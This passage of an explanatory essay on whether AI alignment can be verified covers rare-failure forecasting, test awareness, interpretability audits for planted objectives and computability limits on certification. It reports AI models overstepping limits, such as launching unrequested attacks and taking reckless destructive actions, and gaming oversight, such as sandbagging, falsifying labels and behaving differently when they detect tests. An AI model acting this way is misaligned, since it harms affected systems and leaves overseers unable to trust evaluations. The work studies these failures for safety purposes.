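Counting failures discards useful information, because two prompts that cause no failures in a test are counted the same, even if one often comes close and the other almost never causes a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

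The highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a fairly regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10^6 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds |
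|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer could make this forecast from the first 1,000 prompts without having seen any failures. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the forecast. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set rather than to two points.

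They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried for the single worst prompt, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give the developer false confidence.

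The researchers also tested misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. That was modestly better than the simpler model's error of 18 points in the same cases.

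This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, but people send language models billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real requests differ in kind from the test prompts.

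This method is even harder to apply to agents. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A coding agent can go outside its repository in many ways over a long session, so a developer would have to run each task hundreds of times to estimate how often that happens. The method would fail if the behaviour depended on a hidden trigger. For example, if developers had tested the *Sleeper Agents* models only with the year 2023, they might have seen no rising trend to extrapolate.

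### When the model recognizes the test

The models in the 2025 anti-scheming experiment often noticed that they were being tested. A model that notices this may respond to the difference between tests and use that the developer is trying to eliminate.

Developers measure evaluation awareness mainly by having another model search the chain of thought for remarks about being evaluated. In its simulation of internal coding work, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's transcripts and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models doing real work. Apollo Research found much higher rates in its own tests. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%.

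A model can think about a test without changing what it does, so OpenAI tries to separate the two. It uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's work, as when an agent remarks that a grader will probably read its output file. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. An agent does this if it leaves a forbidden server alone because it suspects a trap, and its good behaviour is then poor evidence of what it would do with a server that isn't a trap. OpenAI compares tests with a lot of metagaming to tests that the model saw during training. It also concedes that its monitor can only interpret what the model wrote and cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

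OpenAI corrected for test awareness by removing every task in which either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. The check cannot correct for awareness that did not appear in the models' reasoning, and OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not remain readable in the chain of thought.

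Another approach is to make the test harder to recognize. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with GPT-6 Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulations were therefore fairly realistic, but the test measured only Sol's ability to spot them, and Astra may be better at it.

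A developer also cannot assume that awareness of being tested makes the scores look too good. A model that identifies its surroundings as a toy environment may act more carelessly than it would with real data. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, concluded that with so much awareness, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

### The indistinguishability theorem

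Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the underlying problem as a theorem. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Models can vary their behaviour with some cue that is correlated with being tested. They need not understand what the cue means.
- At least two possible models behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in some others.

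A test confined to those situations therefore cannot establish which of the two models the evaluator has. At every step of the test, both models choose each action with the same probability, so every possible transcript is equally likely to come from either. Any score calculated from the transcripts has the same distribution for both, and no rule for interpreting the scores can do better than guessing, however many times the test is repeated.

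The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and someone could fairly object that the assumption almost contains it. I think the theorem is still useful because it shows what a developer has to argue. To infer from good test results that a model is aligned in general, the developer needs some reason, beyond those results, to believe that training did not produce the other model, the one that behaves well only in tests.

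Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge, but only half the layouts in ordinary use have them. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third is trying to minimise steps and takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few guardrails. All three cross safely in the tests, although the second is merely fragile and the third is pursuing a different goal.

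The paper also gives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If tests and use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2*I*), where *I* measures how much information the model has about whether it is being tested or used. If it has no information, it must behave the same in both. A cue that lets the model guess correctly 60% of the time, instead of 50%, gives an *I* of about 0.02, so its failure rates in tests and use could differ by up to 20 percentage points.

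This standard is demanding for very rare failures. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to make tests so realistic that the model's guesses about whether it was being tested were right at most 50.005% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the real transcript in OpenAI's simulation 57.4% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable, because Sol saw the real and simulated transcripts side by side and a model under test does not, but the gap is large. A model that can tell tests from real use may still behave the same way in both.

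Santos-Grueiro trained a small open-weights model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently on equivalent prompts without that signal, which shows that such a model can exist. The demonstration used ordinary supervised training and no harmful content. Because Santos-Grueiro created the habit deliberately, the result does not show whether, or how often, normal training produces such models.

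Despite the theorem, tests can find failures and measure how often they occur under the tested conditions. The 3/*n* bound also remains valid if the tests are a random sample of real use and the model cannot distinguish them from other use. The theorem does not imply that any current model has hidden aims. It covers only evidence from behaviour, so it leaves open whether an evaluator could learn more by examining the model's internals.

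### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most tests in the system card support this. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When its search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra.

AISI's simulation, published on 28 September, gave the opposite ranking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

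| Unwanted action | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or gets around an action that an automatic reviewer has blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Attacks an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in a research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
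| Completes an unrequested attack on simulated outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking. OpenAI also ran its hacking test without cyber safeguards, so this cannot explain why the two tests conflict. But 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would encounter, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour.

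The boundary was less clear in AISI's test than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's hacking test gives the model an assigned target and plants weaknesses in two services elsewhere in the test system. AISI's simulation makes it look as if internet access was left on by accident, after earlier attempts at the task have failed. In an earlier round, which OpenAI describes in its system card, the instructions did not mention the internet, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

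Clear instructions therefore made a very large difference, but two failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, and both were failures to obey an explicit limit. Vague wording doesn't fully excuse the other attacks either. AISI examined a subset of transcripts in which attacks were more likely. In every one, Astra had considered what was in scope, and it often went ahead anyway. The rate was also 12% before release but 29.2% in September, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either figure as a general rate.

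Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a workplace, a person might have refused. The simulation shows what can happen when nobody is there to answer, which is common for an agent that works alone for hours.

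The headline rate counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try and fail. OpenAI's hacking test counts serious attempts, so the percentages are hard to compare directly. But skill is unlikely to fully explain Astra's higher rate, because AISI also found that Astra generally engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

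AISI says the main limitation of its results is the model's awareness of the simulation. Astra frequently considered that its environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. In OpenAI's test, such awareness could lower the failure rate, because a model that suspected a trap would have a reason to behave well. In AISI's, it could raise the failure rate, because a model that recognized the simulation might conclude that an attack could not hurt anyone. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

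Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. During one of its hacking evaluations earlier in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's claim is well supported for the behaviours it measured, including several that matter in everyday office and coding work, but AISI's result is a good reason not to extend the claim to every setting. AISI designed its simulation around failures that had already happened, and thinks evaluators could find many more problems this way. According to AISI, how to find failures that no earlier model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

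## Can examining a model's internals show what it is aiming at?

If two models behave identically in every test but differently elsewhere, something inside them must differ. Developers can record every number their models compute, so they might be able to find the difference without first provoking the bad behaviour, though the hard part is working out what the numbers mean.

### Reading activations

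Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every word or piece of a word in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these activations to neural activity in the brain, because both carry information that people cannot read directly.

The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. Suppose a developer wants to know when the coding agent is about to log in with someone else's password. It collects recordings of the agent at work, marks the ones that led to an unauthorized login, and takes the activation vector *h* from one layer. Training then looks for a list of numbers *w* and a single number *b* that bring

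σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

close to 1 for the unauthorized logins and close to 0 for everything else. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *w* and adds up the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which also turns a lead in reward score into a chance of being preferred, converts the total into a probability.

A probe can detect only features that someone thought to label, and it may rely on something that often appears alongside the labeled feature. If the word "password" appears in most of the labeled recordings, the probe may have learned to detect talk of passwords rather than the labeled feature. An imprecise probe can still be useful as a classifier that runs while customers use the model, but it is weak evidence about the model's aims.

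Feature methods do not need labels in advance. The most common one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites each activation vector as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, or feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. There can be many thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the *f*s to zero at any given moment. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

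Examining a model's internal features can reveal things nobody was looking for, but people have to guess what each feature represents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found a feature that became active when their model exploited flaws in its training, for instance by recommending films nobody had asked about. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who didn't already know about the model's behaviour might well have labelled the feature "technical writing" and not investigated it further.

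### From correlation to cause

Probes and features both provide correlational evidence. An agent that reads a bug report about a stolen password will probably represent the idea of a stolen password, whether or not it intends to use one. To test whether a representation affects behaviour, researchers alter it by replacing the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction that represents the concept. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If suppressing "unauthorized login" makes the agent stop and report the problem, and the agent otherwise works as before, the representation probably contributed to the login. If the agent can no longer log in to anything, the researchers may have damaged it.

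*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a successful test in which researchers planted hidden objectives in two models and looked for features linked to each objective. One objective was to promote a fictional brand of dessert. Suppressing the linked features reduced the planted behaviour from the top of the measurement scale to zero, and answers to unrelated prompts stayed free of it. But the researchers knew what they had planted and which prompts brought it out, and an auditor usually knows neither.

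An internal representation can affect a model's behaviour without being a goal. The same representation of "access denied" might lead the model to look for another route in one task and to stop in the next. Before calling a representation a goal, an investigator would have to show that it steers the model towards the same outcome in many situations, including ones where the model has to change its methods.

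### The March 2025 auditing game

To test whether auditors can tell what a model is aiming at, researchers can hide an objective in it and ask the auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model they had trained to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws.

They first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 of these flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, and finally to conceal this. In the open replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their version also exploited five flaws it had not been trained to exploit. This suggests that the model had learned something closer to a general aim than a list of habits.

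Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that their techniques included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three teams found the objective. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

The game is therefore only limited evidence that goals can be read from activations. The model's training data included documents describing the flaws it exploited, and the SAE was trained on those documents too. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might not be described in any document. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE that had never processed the planted documents. It still contained the feature for exploiting flaws, but no blinded team used that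 SAE to look for the objective.

People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic repeated this one with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too optimistic.

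### Larger benchmarks

A single planted objective could be unusually easy or hard to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

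An AI agent, usually with one extra tool, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Another model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

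The best tools worked entirely through text. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models given the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. In the hardest group, which combined that training with example conversations, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Extra information can hurt because the agent has to interpret it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false confessions. In another case, the target faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. SAE features did help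 the agent detect a model's bias against AI regulation. It found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, although the best text-based tools found it in 15. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same tools.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to make activations easier to interpret by translating them into ordinary prose. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. Their success rate was only 12% to 15%, according to a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders*. The translations can also contain false claims, as Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks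 But Doesn't Say*, so an auditor has to confirm them another way.

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so its success rates do not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a model that has nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in a game led by AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

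Linear probes for deception did better than reading transcripts, and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks. They also gave false alarms, because the opposing team had taught some models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off the probes. Once the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Auditors do much better when the model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. With transcripts from an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. That audit relied on behaviour, not activations, and the automated agent alone would have singled out only one saboteur. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the rate at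 which models mentioned their planted bias correlated at 0.79 with how often an auditor found it through text alone. A high score on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect how often its models mention their biases.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use these methods on models before release. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated some of its behavioural tests on Claude Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour became slightly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Most other results changed little.

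This may mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it does not suspect a test. But checking whether a situation is a test may also help the model recognize misuse, in real conversations as well as simulated ones. In that case, the researchers suppressed part of a useful defence. The intervention also had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words, so test awareness could influence behaviour more than the researchers measured.

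Internal evidence can also help explain a failure. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A log of commands might not reveal that awareness, which affects the choice of remedy. A model that misunderstands its permissions needs clearer instructions, while one that understands and ignores them needs different incentives in training. The finding does not establish a hidden aim, since the model may only have been trying to finish the user's task.

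### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to look for concepts a model is ready to express. The researchers measured how small changes to a layer's activations affect the model's final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, *J*. To read an activation *h* from the earlier layer, they compute *Jh* and apply the model's own final step, which normally turns its last activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

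When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger set of swaps, the new answer was among the model's top five choices in 88% of trials.

In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "manipulation" and "fake" when the model's output gave no sign of them. When the researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, it sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had been hidden before. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

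An auditor could read such a list without knowing what to look for, which is an advantage over a probe. But a word on the list may not reflect a goal. "Reward" might appear because the model is pursuing reward, or because it has noticed that the user is asking about reward. As with planted features, the researchers knew what these two models had learned.

### What a certificate would require

To certify a model from its internals, an auditor would have to show that the audit would have found a harmful objective if one existed. Researchers usually estimate the chance of detection by planting objectives in models and counting how many the audit finds.

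Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a harmful hidden objective and that the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit detects 58% of these objectives, the best average rate in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 4.5%. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the audit could miss at most 9 in 10,000 hidden objectives. By the 3/*n* bound, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the audit on about 3,300 planted objectives and finding every one, whereas AuditBench has 56 models and 14 behaviours.

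Even models with deliberately planted behaviours are not always a reliable test of an audit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using the smaller Qwen3-14B as a comparison. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only 7 passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other 6, the problem may be the model rather than the audit.

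The tools also leave much of the model unexamined. The part of an activation that the Jacobian lens can describe accounts for at most 10% of its variance. That part strongly affects what the model can report, but other parts also influence its output. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens unless they asked about the part of speech. An objective could similarly shape the model's choices without becoming a concept the model can readily report. SAEs also miss some of the activation, because their sums only approximate it.

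The largest uncertainty is whether success with planted objectives carries over to natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that nobody knows whether a tool's benefit transfers. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training can also make behaviour harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. The benchmark rates could therefore overstate or understate how often these tools would find natural objectives.

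Models such as the one in Anthropic's 2025 reward-hacking study might make better test cases, since that model's wider misalignment developed without anyone rewarding it directly. But researchers recognized the misalignment because it eventually affected the model's behaviour. If an objective has never affected behaviour, researchers have no known answer to check their findings against.

### How partial evidence still helps

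Internal evidence can help a developer even if it isn't enough to certify anything. In AISI's auditing game, probes correctly flagged a sandbagging model when the transcripts misled the auditors.

Finding a suspicious feature is also more informative than finding none, because it gives the developer a hypothesis to test by altering the feature or writing new tasks. The AuditBench agent did this with the model biased against AI regulation, where the features led it to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Missing an objective could be far worse than spending time on a false lead, so a tool that often raises false alarms may still be worth using, provided someone checks them.

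Evidence from a model's internals, like its chain of thought, would lose much of its value if developers rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Dubach raises this risk for translated activations. A developer that finds a bad objective with a probe should therefore correct the behaviour and check the result with a separate method.

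## Can a mathematical proof certify that a model is aligned?

Tests only sample a model's behaviour, and audits of its internals can miss an objective. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every possible input, as the every-input standard requires. Engineers already write such proofs for some ordinary programs, but computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no single method works for every program.

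### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always predict whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument takes four steps:

1. Assume that someone has written a perfect predictor.
2. Use it to build a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the predictor whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
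3. If the predictor answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If it answers no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever the predictor answers, Contrary does the opposite, so the predictor is wrong and cannot have been perfect.

Running the program settles the question only if the program stops, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. Given any program M, we can write a new one that runs M and deletes a database if M ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a checker that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would also solve the halting problem. A similar construction works for any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Properties of a program's text, such as its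 length, are easy to check.

Even a short program can be hard to certify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that the program never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has done.

### Infallible, complete and tractable

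In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies these results to AGI, by which he means a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code. He concludes that no general procedure for certifying the safety of such systems can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible procedure never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, so that doubling the size might multiply the time by eight but would not square it.

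A developer who gives up completeness, and so accepts that some safe programs will be rejected, can still have a fast checker that never approves an unsafe one. Linux uses such a checker for small programs that run inside its core. It rejects any program it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones. This kind of checker can reject a large share of safe programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny model programs, a rule that rejected anything containing the forbidden operation never approved an unsafe program, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe programs with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five.

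Adding rules cannot close this gap completely. Pérez-Acle constructs a program, only slightly longer than the checker, that opens the safe if it finds that the checker has approved it. An infallible checker can never approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe, so it is a safe program that the checker fails to approve.

Allowing a check to take impractically long helps only if the system is finite. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it has done nothing forbidden after 2^*m* steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so the checker can stop. But even 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 10^90 states. A program with unlimited memory may never return to an earlier state, so no waiting time is guaranteed to be long enough.

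The remaining option is to accept occasional mistakes and limit how often they happen. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a method for doing this with a monitor that reviews an agent's actions one at a time. Suppose each task has up to 100 actions, and the developer wants the monitor to allow an unsafe action in at most one task in 100. The developer uses labelled examples to set the monitor's threshold so that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions. Over 100 actions, the chance of a miss then adds up to at most 1%. The method does not assume a particular statistical distribution, but the examples must be representative of the unsafe actions that occur in use, so the guarantee would not hold if a new kind of unsafe action appeared.

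### Rules for programs that agents write

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns an AI agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each program's code to decide whether it may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks a rule, and for every program that obeys it.

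| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Observing one forbidden operation is enough to prove a violation, but no finite record can prove that one will never happen. Leaks are harder to establish, because a difference between two runs may be only a difference in speed. If a program has published a number when the secret is 0 but nothing yet when the secret is 1, the second run may still publish the same number later.

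A time limit makes all three rules checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit expires. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, since a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

These constructions are unusual, and Pérez-Acle measured how often ordinary programs perform the forbidden operation. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% did, usually within the first six steps, and a 128-step test caught all of these. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an agent trying to get a program past the gatekeeper.

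His results also suggest which rules are easier to check. A finite record can establish that a program obtained a signed approval before its first change to a file, and nothing the program does later can change that. A developer who wants checkable evidence should therefore prefer rules like this to a rule that the program must never do harm.

### Do the theorems apply to a neural network?

A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length is a finite system. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its input can be up to 1,000 tokens long, it has about 10^5,000 possible inputs. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking them all, but there are too many for anyone to ever finish.

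A cleverer method might not need to check each input. Whether one exists is a question for complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues on a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The memory needed to verify simple properties of these networks grows exponentially in the worst case.

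Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete, even if a small error is acceptable. One bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but there is no known way to give every safe system a comparably short proof of safety. Yao assumes that the system can learn any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given number of inputs, and that safety means no catastrophic output on any input. The first assumption is reasonable for large networks, and the second is close to the every-input standard.

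Some of Yao's other arguments are weaker. One is that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems, but the solutions to an equation can also occupy zero volume and still be easy to find. Another is that training for capability generally works against safety, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than its less capable predecessor.

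Gumbau Mezquita's theorem applies only partly to a fixed network. In a 2025 article, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI from machines guaranteed to halt, which would make exact checking possible. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite system can still take impossibly long, and that no procedure can certify a property across all finite systems. The time required is a serious obstacle, but a developer needs a certificate for only one checkpoint, not a procedure that works for all finite systems.

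He answers that a system that modifies itself keeps becoming a different system. He proves that no general procedure can predict whether it will still be safe after its next change. A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the weights and checking each new checkpoint before use, but every check is as hard as the first.

An agent is more complicated than a network on its own because it can store files and run programs. Rice's theorem would apply to an agent with unlimited time and storage. Real agents have limited time and storage, so Pérez-Acle's result about time limits fits them better.

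| Result | Publication status | Does it apply to a fixed network with bounded input? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem (1953) | Journal article | No, because the system is finite |
| Katz and colleagues (2017) | Peer-reviewed conference paper | Yes, in the worst case |
| Melo and colleagues (2025) | Peer-reviewed journal article | Yes, exact checking is possible in principle |
| Yao | Preprint | Yes, in the worst case, if the proof is correct |
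| Gumbau Mezquita | Preprint | Only the limit on time |
| Pérez-Acle | Preprint | Not to the network itself, but to programs it writes |

The preprints that rely on Rice's theorem start from well-established mathematics, so how they apply it to AI needs the most scrutiny. Yao relies more on new proofs, and in June 2025 he had not finished a version that a computer could check.

### How much do worst-case results matter?

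The main objection is that all these theorems concern procedures that must work for every system of a general kind, while a developer has only one model to certify. The halting problem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program stops, and engineers often write programs so that this is easy to prove.

Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. But he argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for a general guarantee, because people who ask for one want it to hold in rare and difficult cases too. Open-ended deployment has no obvious restriction that would make the problem easy, since customers can give the coding agent almost any task and attackers can plant text in the files it reads.

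The reply is convincing about inputs but less so about networks. An attacker can choose the worst input for a given model but doesn't usually choose the network. The hardness theorems show only that some networks are difficult to verify, so training might produce one that is easier to check than the worst case. However, current training doesn't select for this, and the theorems give no reason to expect it. Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that no existing method that acts on the model itself gives a guarantee covering everything the model might do.

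A proof that a model is aligned would also need a precise definition of a misaligned action, which is hard to write for anything broader than a list of permitted systems.

### Systems built so that they can be verified

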